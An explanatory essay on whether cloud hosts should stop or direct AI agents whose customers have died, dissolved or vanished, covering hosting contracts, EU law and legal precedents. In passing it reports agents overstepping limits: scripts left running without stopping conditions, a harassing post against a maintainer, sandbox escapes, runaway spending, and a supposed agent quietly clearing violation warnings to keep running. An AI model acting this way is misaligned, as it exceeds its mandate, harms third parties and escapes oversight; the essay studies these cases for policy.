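# Should cloud and compute providers control AI agents whose customers are gone?

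## How an AI agent can keep running after its customer is gone

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions over many steps, without a person approving each one. It may run code, send messages or pay for things. Many agents run on rented computers, and the company that rents them out, also called a cloud provider or compute provider, is the agent's host. The customer is the person or organisation that holds the account with the host.

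When a customer dies, goes out of business, changes jobs or loses interest, the computer they rented keeps running until somebody switches it off or the money runs out. Until then, an agent on it can keep following its last instructions. An agent still running when no reachable person has authority over it is an unsupervised agent. Its host may be the only party left that can stop it. Should hosts have a right or a duty to do so, and should they ever give the agent new instructions? In any of these roles, the host would be a backstop, a party that acts only when everyone with a better claim to act is absent.

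### What an agent needs, and who supplies it

To keep running, an agent needs a machine, access to a model, credentials for the services it uses, and money to pay for them. Several companies may be involved. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents run in February 2026 while twenty researchers tried to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a slice of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one) at the cloud company Fly.io. The virtual machine ran OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to files, timers and messaging. The model ran elsewhere. Some agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus, and others used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents used Proton for email and Discord for chat. A single agent therefore depended on four companies, none of which had any particular reason to know about the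 other three.

Fly.io was a bare host in this arrangement, meaning that it rented out machines but did not supply the AI model. Anthropic and Moonshot AI sell hosted-model services, which run a model on the seller's side and send back its answers. A bare host can see whether a machine is on, how much traffic passes through it and whether the customer pays. A hosted-model service receives the text of every request the agent sends it, which reveals much more about what the agent is doing, but it does not control the machine. Some large cloud companies provide both services. A customer who rents a powerful enough machine doesn't need a hosted-model service, because the machine can run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download.

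Resellers can also make it harder for a host to tell that the person behind an agent is gone. A web agency may rent fifty machines and let them out to its own clients, and a service such as OpenRouter passes requests on to models that other companies run. The host's records then list the reseller as the customer, and the reseller is still solvent and reachable, while the client who set up the agent may be gone. The payment may not identify the client either. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenRouter among the services that accept cryptocurrency, which software can spend without a bank account.

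Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the agent into email, databases and payment systems. They are usually stored on the machine, and a key can keep working after the person who created it dies.

The agent also doesn't need a person to prompt it. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that by default prompts the model every 30 minutes to look through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention. It can also run jobs at set times. In one test described by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file. Nobody had asked for permanent monitoring, but the agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete.

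The same experiment is also somewhat reassuring, because the agents rarely used their timers unless their owners told them to. They also kept coming back to people for instructions, even after an explicit request to act on their own. An agent left alone that winter might have spent most of its time waking up, finding nothing on its list and stopping. Newer models have replaced the ones in the experiment, so this is weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026.

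When an operator vanishes, how long the agent keeps running depends on how its account is funded. A monthly card payment may last until the card expires, and a prepaid balance lasts until the agent has spent it. The AI agent astral100 writes in an essay, "When an agent's operator walks away, the agent just stops." This must often be true, since the machine goes off when the bill lapses. But the essay's example is an agent called Cassi, whose operator shut it down on purpose over security concerns.

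An agent could in principle also earn enough to cover its own running costs. Qu and colleagues state the condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends over the same period on model calls, outside tools, the machine and its storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. In April 2026 they saw only limited evidence that agents could meet this condition for long. They also point out that an agent running on a single host stops when that host shuts the machine down, however much money the agent has.

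### An invented example

In this invented example, two people run a small firm whose agent collects data from public websites and sells reports to subscribers. The agent's machine costs $120 a month and its model calls cost $280, both charged to one hosting account that holds $6,000 of prepaid credit. The founders dissolve the firm but leave the account open, because each assumes the other has closed it.

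At $400 a month, the credit lasts 15 months. Sales don't extend this because subscribers pay into the firm's bank account, not the hosting account. If the agent could pay its own hosting bill, $400 a month in sales would keep it running indefinitely. If the model calls stopped but the machine stayed on, the credit would last 50 months, though the machine would do very little. Throughout this time, the customer's account with the host remains in good standing, with no missed payments and perhaps no complaints.

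### How customers disappear

Dissolution is only one way a provider can lose a customer, and the way it happens matters because in some cases a person with authority still exists.

If a sole account holder dies, the host sees charges continue as before, and later perhaps a declined card. Unless a relative writes in, the host can't tell the dead customer from a satisfied one. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of design fiction, imagines a more extreme case in which agents run on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. An agent there stops only when its wallet runs out of money, and anyone can revive it by adding funds, even decades later. In one scene, a family holds the death certificate, the will and a court order but has no one to serve them on. On an ordinary cloud, the family could serve them on the host, which is why the question of the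 host's role arises.

When a company dissolves, its assets may have a legal owner but nobody managing them. In the United Kingdom, a dissolved company "can no longer do or receive anything", according to the tax manual page *BVG1030*. All its assets pass to the Crown as ownerless property, according to the government's guidance *Claiming money or property from a dissolved company*. If the invented firm were British, the Crown could own the agent's data without knowing that the agent exists. The Crown might also own the unspent credit, if the hosting contract makes it refundable. *Send a cash balance to the Treasury Solicitor (CB1)* requires anyone forwarding a dissolved company's money to give the company's name, number and last registered office. A host that knows its customer only by an email address and a card could not provide these details. A creditor can also ask a court to restore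 the company, which may then want its data.

When an employee who owns an agent leaves, by contrast, the customer is still there. Microsoft uses the word "orphaned" for an agent whose owner has left the organisation or changed roles, and its administration tools let the organisation give the agent a new owner, block it or delete it. Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* flags busy projects whose owners have all left the company or been inactive on the project for 90 days, and recommends a new owner to the customer's organisation. The host sees a corporate account that is paid on time and has one silent user. Somebody still has authority over the agent, so the host should notify that person before suspending it.

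Neglect is harder to identify, because the customer is alive and reachable in principle but has stopped checking on the agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports a survey in which 82% of organisations had, in the past year, discovered at least one agent or automated workflow that their security or IT staff had not known about. The Alliance, an industry body, adds that an agent nobody formally registered is unlikely to be formally retired. The Paypers reports that the survey had 418 respondents and that Token Security, a security vendor with an interest in the result, commissioned it. An agent unknown to the security team may still be known to the colleague who built it, so the 82% figure measures poor record-keeping rather than the number of unsupervised agents.

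A thief who hijacks an account takes control of it from the rightful customer, who may be unaware of the theft or dead. The host may notice an odd login, or it may notice nothing, because the thief has good reason to keep paying the bill. To the host, a hijacked account can look more closely managed than the dissolved firm's.

In nearly all these cases, the host must judge from an account and a payment method, which makes the cases hard to tell apart.

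### What a host can do

A host that suspects an agent has no one in charge has four options. It can do nothing, which in the invented example means continuing to collect $400 a month. It can suspend the agent, stopping the workload but keeping the data so that someone can restart it. It can terminate the account and, after a set period, delete the data. Contracts set the grounds and the deadlines for this. Or it can direct the agent by giving it instructions or changing what it does.

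Directing the agent would involve the host more in the customer's business than switching it off, though it can sound like a milder step. A bare host can suspend a machine without knowing anything about what is on it. To tell the firm's agent to stop taking new subscribers, finish the reports it owes and issue refunds, the host would have to read the customer's files, decide what the agent ought to be doing, and act on that decision in the customer's name. Changing the instructions might not be technically hard. OpenClaw keeps them in ordinary text files and feeds them to the model at every turn, so a host able to write to the disk could redirect the agent by editing a file.

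The law could give hosts either a right or a duty to take each of these steps. A host with a right to suspend an agent may choose whether to stop it, and the customer has no valid claim against the host if it does. If the host has a duty to suspend, a regulator or an injured outsider can hold it to account for failing to act. Hosts with only a right may never check, since checking costs money and the bills are still being paid. A duty would give them a reason to monitor customers they would otherwise leave alone, and to stop some agents that they should not. The law could also combine rights and duties, for example by requiring hosts to suspend agents, permitting them to terminate agents after a year, and forbidding them to direct agents.

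### The record so far

Publicised cases of agents behaving badly in 2026 mostly involve agents whose owners were present. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September. In all three, agents escaped a sandbox, the closed software environment meant to contain them, and none involved an agent whose customer was gone.

In July 2026, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) disclosed an intrusion into the ministry's systems, based on files that the intruders left exposed on a rented server in Hong Kong. An open-source agent called Hermes had done much of the work of exploring the ministry's network. "Unattended" refers to a setting that turns off the agent's requests for human approval. An operator was there all along. The logs show the agent working on the operator's instructions,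 and its configuration recorded the address of someone who had connected to the server. The host might have had excellent reasons to cut off the server, but it could not have truthfully cited an absent customer as one of them.

A closer case is MJ Rathbun, an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent then published a long post attacking him. In his account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh described the agent's owner as unknown. The owner later came forward anonymously and explained that the agent ran on a virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The owner had supervised it only through replies of five to ten words. Shambaugh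 estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the post without direction. The owner let the agent run for six more days after the post went up.

For those six days, an outsider could not have distinguished this agent from one whose owner was dead, though its owner was alive and apparently reading the news about it. Anyone who had suspended the agent because they thought nobody was in charge would have been wrong about that, even if stopping it was a good idea.

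Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun as an example of agents that fund themselves. In this project, launched in 2024, agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to cover their costs and produce successor agents. Some of these lineages have died out under market pressure. Spore.fun is real, but the future Hu and Fangting imagine, in which such agents have no owners, is fiction.

None of these is a documented case of an agent that kept running after its customer had died or dissolved. This may be because such agents are rare and most stop when their bills go unpaid. Others may go unnoticed, since cases generally come to light when an agent harms or annoys someone who then looks for its owner. Nobody would have a reason to look for the owner of the invented firm's agent, which quietly sold reports for 15 months.

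## What cloud contracts already let a host do

The invented firm's host could stop the agent without a new law. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may end its contract with any customer, for any reason, on 30 days' notice under its customer agreement of 1 June 2026 (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud had the same right under its 2025 terms of service. If a host with these terms heard that the founders had gone, it could close the account without proving anything about who was in charge.

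Suspending the agent would take more justification than terminating the customer's account, even though suspension is milder. Both companies need a listed reason to suspend a customer, but either can terminate without one by giving a month's warning. This makes sense for a customer who is present, because a month is long enough to move to another host, while a sudden stop could ruin a day's business. If the customer is gone, nobody uses the month to move, the agent keeps running, and the host may then delete data that a suspension would have kept.

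### The listed reasons

AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use endangers security, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It may do the same to a customer that has materially breached the contract, left a bill unpaid or stopped operating. The liability ground is broad, since an agent that sends one defamatory email could expose somebody to a lawsuit.

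Google Cloud's 2025 list is somewhat narrower. Google may suspend at once to protect its services or other customers, to comply with the law, if it suspects an outsider has got into the account, or if the customer breaks certain listed restrictions. The third ground would cover a thief who hijacks a dead customer's account, if Google noticed. For other breaches of its acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, Google first gives the customer 24 hours to fix the problem.

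Both companies treat an email as received once they have sent it, and AWS adds that this holds whether or not the customer gets it. An email to a dead founder's mailbox therefore satisfies the contract. The host does not have to wait for a reply, so it has no reason to check whether one came.

Microsoft's terms for Azure, its cloud service, have given customers more time. The Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement, the long-standing contract for people who bought Azure through Microsoft's website, requires Microsoft to give 30 days' notice before suspending for non-payment. Microsoft must also limit any suspension to the part of the service that needs it. It has since moved many customers to a newer agreement.

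| | AWS, June 2026 | Google Cloud, 2025 | Azure, Online Subscription Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for an unpaid bill | At once, on notice | At once | After 30 days' notice |
| Suspension for breaking the acceptable use policy | At once, on notice | After 24 hours to fix it, or at once in some cases | On notice, or at once if Microsoft thinks it necessary |
| Earliest termination if nobody fixes the problem | 30 days after suspension | 30 days after written notice of a material breach | 60 days after suspension |

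These terms change at very different rates. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) lists twelve updates to the customer agreement between January 2024 and June 2026. Most concern postal addresses or which Amazon subsidiary signs the contract, and none alters the suspension clause. Google revises its terms more often and has been widening its powers. Under a revision of 2 September 2026, Google can terminate at once for a breach that it reasonably thinks the customer cannot cure. The previous version always allowed 30 days, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks online contracts. The new clause concerns breaches that are incurable in themselves, so reading it to cover customers who merely fail to answer would be a stretch, even though an absent customer cannot cure anything.

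### When the bill goes unpaid

When a charge to an AWS customer's card fails, AWS may try any other valid payment method on the account and add interest of 1.5% a month. The agreement sets no minimum number of reminders, so AWS may suspend the account after a single notice, as soon as the payment is overdue. If nobody has paid within 30 days of the suspension, AWS may terminate the account immediately.

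What happens to the data depends on who ended the contract and why. For 30 days after a customer closes an account, AWS promises not to remove their content because of the closure. AWS makes no such promise to a customer it terminates for cause. An absent customer's data could therefore disappear about a month after the agent stops, though AWS can keep it longer.

Google may also suspend as soon as a payment is late. According to Google Cloud's documentation, suspending a billing account suspends every resource attached to it. If the account stays invalid for "a protracted period", Google may permanently remove some of those resources. The documentation gives no number of days, so an heir or a liquidator cannot tell how long they have. Even after somebody pays, the customer may have to restart some services by hand. A brief card failure could therefore shut down an unsupervised agent for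 good, because nobody is there to restart it.

Azure's older agreement spreads the same steps over at least 90 days. Microsoft must give 30 days' notice before suspending a subscription, then wait another 60 days before it may terminate the subscription and delete the data. RunPod, a specialist host that rents out graphics processors for AI work, can complete the process much faster, possibly before a relative gains access to the account. It bills against a prepaid balance, and its documentation has told customers that it stops their machines when the balance is about to run out and may delete them once it is gone.

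Hosts wrote these procedures to collect debts, and they are moving towards acting before a debt exists. According to ConductAtlas, since September 2026 Google may suspend a customer who has not yet missed a payment, if the customer pays by a slow method such as a bank transfer and Google reasonably sees a risk of non-payment. Google could already require risky customers to buy credit in advance for some services. Prepayment protects the host from an unpaid bill, but it also lengthens the time an agent can run with nobody watching, because a customer can pay for a year and disappear the next day.

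### Fifteen months, or never

Similarly, the invented firm has $6,000 of credit, which lasts 15 months at $400 a month. The non-payment procedure begins only after that, when a charge fails.

Now suppose the agent can put its earnings toward its hosting bill. If it earns r dollars a month, and r is less than 400, the credit lasts 6,000 ÷ (400 − r) months. The agent runs for 30 months if it earns $200 a month and for 60 months if it earns $300. If it earns $500, it covers its costs and adds $100 a month to the balance, so the non-payment procedure never begins. The balance stands at $7,500 when the original credit would have run out.

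Shutting down accounts for non-payment therefore stops some abandoned agents, but only by accident. It stops idle agents and any others that earn less than they cost to run, whether they are dangerous, harmless or useful. Agents that earn enough to pay their bills keep running, and these generally have the most power to act, because they can also buy data, hire other services and pay for a second machine.

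The backstop is also slow when an agent spends quickly. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the fullest published account of one such case. On 9 May 2026, an agent acting for someone called JertLinc asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running the kind of equipment that carries internet traffic. The agent was trying to index the network, and it had a key that let it rent machines from AWS.

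It rented far too many. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the agent's plan called for five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When the deployment failed, the agent tried again with the same template, and each attempt created duplicate machines. Nothing capped its spending. (Cross names Lan Tian as the operator, but Lan Tian was a bystander writing about JertLinc's agent.)

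After about a day, the operator replied on the agent's request to join the network that they had shut the agent down because of the expense and the charges to their card. A message to the DN42 mailing list about an hour later put the bill at $6,531.30 and asked for donations. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, notes that all of this comes from Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's own reports, since outsiders cannot check the original messages. Cross reports that AWS later cut the bill to $1,894.

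The bill works out at about $272 an hour. At that rate, the hypothetical firm's credit, enough for 15 months of ordinary running, would be gone in 22 hours. That firm had prepaid, but AWS normally bills monthly, after the customer has used the service, though it may bill sooner if it suspects fraud or non-payment. An agent that kept up the DN42 rate for 30 days would owe nearly $196,000 before an ordinary monthly charge could fail. AWS might well step in sooner, and account limits might stop the agent from renting more machines. In May, however, a person ended the spending after looking at a card statement.

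The agent had one other limit, an AWS key that it told the DN42 administrators would expire the following week. An expired key would have stopped it from renting more machines, but the ones it already had might have kept running. Customers can set that kind of limit before they disappear, and it works at any level of income.

### When an agent breaks the rules

An agent that can pay its bills can still lose its machine by breaking the host's acceptable use policy. The process usually starts with an outside complaint or the host's own monitoring. Google is better placed to detect violations than a host that only rents out machines, because it also sells models. Its automated tools check its generative AI services for abuse, and under its 2025 terms Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts to decide whether a violation has occurred. It may also review a customer's applications and data when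 investigating a possible breach.

Google then emails the customer and asks them to correct the violation. If it isn't corrected within 24 hours, Google may suspend the service until it is. The customer cannot count on having those 24 hours, because the same terms allow immediate suspension for breaching certain restrictions, including the one against using the service in breach of the policy. The 24-hour rule was still in Google's terms of 12 October 2026, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas.

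After a suspension, Google emails instructions for appealing to the owner, who can fill in a form in its online console. In its 2025 terms, Google promises to lift an immediate suspension once the cause is resolved and, unless the law forbids it, to give the reason if the customer asks. AWS makes neither promise in its customer agreement, which has no appeal procedure. An American customer who disputes a suspension must first send a letter to AWS's registered agent in Washington State, then go to arbitration or, if the claim qualifies, small claims court.

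This process works fairly well as a backstop for an unsupervised agent. An absent owner does not read the warning, fix the violation or appeal, so the agent stops and stays stopped without the host having to find out whether anyone was in charge.

The weakness is that Google checks only whether the violation has ended, and an agent could end it without a person. If it had access to the account's mailbox, it could read the warning, stop the offending activity and continue its other work. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had email accounts and could edit their own files, so this would not require unusual abilities. The process also never begins if an agent breaks no rules. The invented firm's agent, for example, sells its reports without bothering anyone, so the host has no reason to write to it.

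### Suspended and orphaned projects

Google Cloud has a separate category for resources that nobody owns. It organises what a customer rents into projects, each with one or more owners. It may suspend a project or a user for breaking its terms, and if the suspended user is a project's only owner, it suspends the project too. It shuts down whatever is running and emails the owner about how to appeal.

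An orphaned project, by contrast, has no owner, typically because every owner's Google account has been deleted. A project whose only owner is suspended is not orphaned. Google Cloud marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and deletes it about 30 days later. That gives a family or a liquidator roughly ten months to recover the data, although some stored files are deleted much sooner. Google marks an orphaned project for deletion immediately, unless one of six exceptions applies.

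The exceptions would spare almost any working agent, since one that calls Google's services and pays for them meets at least two. Google does not mark an orphaned project for deletion if its logs contain some API activity, if it has a live application on Google's App Engine service, or if it is linked to a billing account. Google also exempts projects that belong to an organisation, have ties to a company's Google Workspace domain, or have certain reserved quotas.

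Suppose the invented firm had run its agent on Google Cloud, and the project's only owner was a founder who deleted their Google account when leaving. The project would become orphaned, and nobody could log in to it. Google would not mark it for deletion, because it would still have a billing account with credit. Orphaned projects can apparently keep running, since Google advises billing administrators on how to stop the charges for them. The agent would keep running too, and the founder could no longer switch it off. If the founder had died instead and the Google account remained, the project would not count as orphaned.

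Google has a procedure for confirming that a project's owners are not responding. It starts when somebody asks customer support for access to a project that belongs to no organisation. Support must write to every registered owner at every address on file, waiting at least three business days, or 72 hours, after each attempt, and up to a week in total. If nobody replies, support treats the project as orphaned, even though the owners' accounts still exist. The person asking must then prove a legitimate claim, for example with approval from the billing administrator, control of the company's domain, or details that only an insider would know.

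This is the closest thing in these companies' terms and documentation to a test for an absent customer, but Google uses it to decide who may have access, not whether to stop anything. Nothing in it would prevent Google from also writing to the owners of a project that had drawn a complaint and waiting the same week for a reply. Google currently runs the test only when someone claims access, and there may be no such person when an agent has no owner.

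Google will not give a reseller access to a client's project, but the reseller can disable billing on it, which stops the charges. If a web agency is the reseller and its client has disappeared, the agency can cut off the client's agent without being able to see what it was doing.

### Absence as a ground in itself

AWS comes closest to treating a customer's absence as grounds for suspension. It may suspend a customer that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course" or that is going through bankruptcy, liquidation, dissolution or a similar proceeding. The invented firm would qualify, so AWS could suspend its agent on the day it learned of the dissolution, even with $6,000 still in the account. AWS could terminate after 30 days, or at once if it judged that the problem could not be fixed.

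The host would first have to learn of the dissolution, and nothing in the agreement requires it to check. The clause also describes businesses. A freelancer who dies has arguably ceased to operate, but a hobbyist was never operating in the ordinary course of business. The clause does not cover an owner who has merely lost interest.

The clause names bankruptcy, but a bankrupt company usually still has a trustee or administrator with authority over its property, including its agents. Under United States bankruptcy law, courts generally do not enforce terms that end a contract merely because one side has gone bankrupt. The clause is therefore easier to enforce when a firm has dissolved and nobody is in charge than when a bankrupt firm is under a trustee or administrator.

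Google's 2025 terms had a similar clause, which let either side terminate if the other "ceases its business operations" or remained in insolvency proceedings for 90 days. Google removed termination for insolvency on 13 October 2025, according to its log of changes to the terms (Google Cloud, 2026). The June 2026 version of the clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, mentions neither insolvency nor a customer that has closed down. Google would now need another ground to terminate, or would have to give 30 days' notice.

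Google kept a clause on inactivity. Under the 2025 terms, Google Cloud could end service to a project on 30 days' notice if, for 60 days, the project had incurred no fees and either the customer had not opened the console or the project had no network activity. Google still had an inactivity clause in September 2026, though the periods may have changed. Sixty days without a visit from the customer is a fair first sign that nobody is in charge, but the no-fees condition excludes every agent that pays for its machine. Like the rules on non-payment and orphaned projects, the clause exists to clear away unused accounts, and a paying agent's account is in use.

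Cloud contracts have begun to mention AI agents. Google Cloud added terms for "Agentic AI Services" in April 2025 and defined those services in early 2026. In October 2026 it extended its list of forbidden uses to cover AI agents by name, according to ConductAtlas. Customers may not, for example, use an agent for high-risk activities or to mine cryptocurrency without permission, and they must defend Google against claims that arise from such breaches. These rules are written for a customer who is using the agent and can be held responsible for it, and none of the changes covers an agent whose customer is gone.

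AWS's customer agreement still uses "agents" in the old legal sense of people who act on someone's behalf, as in "your contractors, agents or End Users". But it also makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, authorised or not, which is broad enough to cover the actions of a software agent. That responsibility is of little use to an injured third party when the customer has dissolved.

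Neither contract gives the host power to direct an agent. AWS promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law. Both companies also state that the contract makes neither side the other's representative, and AWS adds that neither may bind the other. A host that rewrote the firm's agent to issue refunds would be using the customer's content for a purpose outside the contract and making commitments on the firm's behalf without authority.

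### Limits from European law

The contracts leave so much to the host that the firmer limits come from legislation. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all hosts since February 2024, counts cloud companies as hosting services. When a host suspends a customer because the customer's material is illegal or breaks the host's terms, Article 17 requires the host to give the customer a statement of reasons no later than the day the suspension begins. The statement must include the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools in the decision, and how the customer can challenge it.

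The duty to explain a suspension under Article 17 would not stop a host from acting against an unsupervised agent. It applies only if the host has electronic contact details for the customer, and the host can meet it even if nobody reads the statement. Article 17 does not cover suspension for an unpaid bill, because the reason has nothing to do with the customer's material, and it probably does not cover suspension purely because the customer has vanished. A European customer would therefore have a right to an explanation if they were cut off for an agent's bad post, but probably not if they were cut off because they seemed to be dead.

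The EU's Data Act guarantees customers who switch cloud companies at least 30 days to retrieve their data. Google Cloud has written the switching procedure into its terms for customers with a billing address in the European Economic Area. After the customer sends an exit notice, there is a 14-day intake period, then 30 days to start the move, 30 days to carry it out, and at least 30 more to recover data, for a minimum of 104 days. If the move is not technically feasible in 30 days, Google may extend it to as long as seven months.

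This protection does almost nothing for an absent customer. Only an authorised representative can send the exit notice that starts it, so it never begins for a firm with no representatives left. Under Google's terms, the company's right to terminate for a material breach that the customer has not fixed also overrides the switching rules. On Google's reading, a customer who vanishes and stops paying cannot rely on the 30 days.

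A customer could also disappear while leaving Google. After the move, the customer has 180 days to confirm that it is complete. If it doesn't, Google treats the exit notice as withdrawn and the contract continues. A firm that gave notice, copied its data elsewhere and dissolved before confirming would still be a Google customer, and any agent it left behind could keep running as long as the account's bills were paid.

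## The case for leaving suspension to contract and the host's discretion

If hosts can already stop almost any agent under their contracts, the law could leave the decision to them. People might support this for opposite reasons. Some would want a host to act like a utility and stop a machine only for non-payment, a clear breach or a court order, because they think a host has no standing to judge what its customers run. Others would let a host suspend any agent it reasonably believes is ownerless, and would protect the host from lawsuits if it acts in good faith.

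Neither neutrality nor protected discretion would require hosts to look for unsupervised agents. The two views differ over an agent that pays its bills and breaks no rules, like the invented firm's. A neutral host would leave it running, while a host with protected discretion could stop it after learning that the firm had dissolved. Both views grew out of disputes about websites, so some of the reasoning behind them doesn't apply well to agents.

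### The host as a utility

Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack and speeds up their delivery, has argued for neutrality in detail. In August 2022, when more than a fifth of the web relied on the company, Prince and Starzak explained in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* when it would cut a customer off. Cloudflare had already withdrawn protection from two sites because it found them reprehensible: the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017 and the conspiracy forum 8chan in 2019. After each decision, many more authoritarian governments asked Cloudflare to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justification back to it.

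Prince and Starzak concluded that Cloudflare should not have this power. They argued that a telephone company does not disconnect a customer for racist remarks, and a fire department does not check a householder's morals before putting out a fire. In their view, a private company lacks the "political legitimacy" to decide what stays online, so legislatures and courts should make such decisions.

The worry about precedent applies to agents too. Suppose a host suspends any agent whose owner has not answered the host's emails for a week. A government that has jailed a dissident could report the dissident's agent as abandoned, and the host would find that its emails had gone unanswered. A host that acts only on court orders can refuse to suspend the agent on the basis of that report.

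A host would still have to decide which courts to obey. When a court bans material in one country, Cloudflare generally blocks it only there. It more often fights orders against services it cannot restrict by country, because complying would apply the strictest law everywhere. A host that suspends a machine faces the same problem, because the machine stops for everyone.

Much of the rest of Cloudflare's argument does not apply to hosts, and Cloudflare does not apply it to them. Prince and Starzak defended neutrality for security services and for basic internet functions, such as looking up web addresses. Where Cloudflare stores a customer's material, it keeps the discretion to remove anything it believes is illegal or harmful, including malware. Removing protection from a site lets attackers decide whether it stays online, whereas a host can take the material down itself. Cloudflare's 2019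 post *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds* describes passing complaints on to the hosting provider for that reason.

Prince and Starzak also held that the organisation closest to the material is best placed to judge it. If one shop on a platform with millions of shops breaks the rules, Cloudflare does not automatically cut off the platform. Under this principle, a host usually stays out of its customers' affairs. But when the customer is gone, the next closest organisation is the reseller, if there is one, and otherwise the host.

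European law has a similar order of preference. Under the recitals (explanatory notes) of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, people harmed by illegal material should try to resolve the matter without involving the host where possible. If they need a provider's help, they should go to the one with the technical ability to act. Article 8 also prevents governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what customers store. This favours a fairly passive host, but it assumes there is a customer to deal with.

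Critics object that neutrality protects harmful customers as long as they pay. The ADL, an American civil rights group that tracks extremism, criticises Cloudflare for presenting itself as a neutral "pass-through" and contrasts it with AWS, which explicitly prohibits some uses. If an AI agent harassed people in ways that no contract clause clearly covered, a neutral host would likewise keep taking its money until a court intervened.

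It may be unclear who is responsible for harm an agent causes, which complicates the usual reply that victims can sue whoever is responsible. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment and hacked other companies, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law was unclear on who was liable. Both of those developers still exist, but a victim of the invented firm's agent would have to work out who was liable and might then find that the defendant had dissolved.

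A better reply from defenders of neutrality is that the victim can ask a court to order the host to stop the agent. The Digital Services Act allows such orders even when the host is not liable, so nobody has to settle first who owes damages. But the victim must know where the agent runs and be able to pay a lawyer. Courts may also be too slow, since the DN42 agent ran up a bill of more than $6,500 in about a day.

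### Parler and the limits of a customer's rights

In January 2021 a court considered how much discretion a contract gives a host. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, claimed 15 million accounts and had been an AWS customer since June 2018. AWS said it had repeatedly warned Parler about posts that encouraged violence in the weeks before it suspended the account. Parler acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might encourage violence. On 9 January, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 the following night. Parler went offline and sued on the morning of 11 January.

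Parler asked the court to make AWS restore service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later, in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler had alleged that AWS conspired with Parler's rival Twitter in breach of antitrust law, broke the hosting contract, and wrongfully interfered with Parler's business. Rothstein called the antitrust evidence "dwindlingly slight". Parler had complained that AWS tolerated the same conduct from Twitter's users, but AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. On the interference claim, Rothstein found little more than speculation that AWS had acted for an improper purpose.

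The contract claim is the most relevant to agents. Parler argued that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach, and one clause did allow termination if a breach remained uncured after 30 days. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had a right to suspend, which it had against any customer in breach. Parler did not deny being in breach, so Rothstein found that it was unlikely to win. AWS maintained that it had only suspended the account, but she thought the distinction made no difference at that stage because the same grounds justified both suspension and termination. AWS's 2026 agreement usually requires it to wait 30 days after suspending an account before terminating it.

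The ruling was preliminary, and neither side had yet had to hand over its internal documents. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that Parler could still pursue its claims and was using a Russian-owned service to keep a bare-bones site online. Amazon had also suggested that section 230, a federal liability shield, could defeat the antitrust claim, but Rothstein did not address that argument, according to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*. She decided the contract claim on the words of the agreement and Parler's failure to deny the breach.

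A host could not rely on a breach to suspend the invented firm's agent, but AWS could cite its clause on customers that have ceased to operate. A court that read the contract as Rothstein did would probably accept this. The dissolved firm also could not sue unless someone first had it restored.

### Why a host might want a shield

A shield could still help the host, even though the contract already protects it well, because the contract binds only the host and its customer. The firm's subscribers never agreed to AWS's terms. One of them might sue when the reports stopped, and the host would have to pay to defend even a weak claim.

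A shield might also keep the law from punishing hosts that try to help. In the 1990s, when an online service removed some offensive material, some American courts held it liable for the material it missed. A service could avoid this liability by removing nothing. Similarly, a host that screened for ownerless agents and missed one might fare worse in court than a host that had never looked.

Congress dealt with the earlier problem in 1996 through section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its best-known provision, (c)(1), prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Provision (c)(2) more directly protects a service's discretion. Under *47 USCS § 230*, a service is not liable for voluntarily restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

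A cloud host probably qualifies, because the statute defines a service to include systems that give many users access to a server. The statute could also cover suspending the machine that ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer in a blog post, because the host could reasonably consider the post harassment.

Suspending an agent that publishes nothing, however, such as one that only moves money between accounts, doesn't restrict anyone's access to material. The invented firm's agent is a closer case, because suspending it would make its reports unavailable. But the host would be objecting to the absence of an owner, not to the reports.

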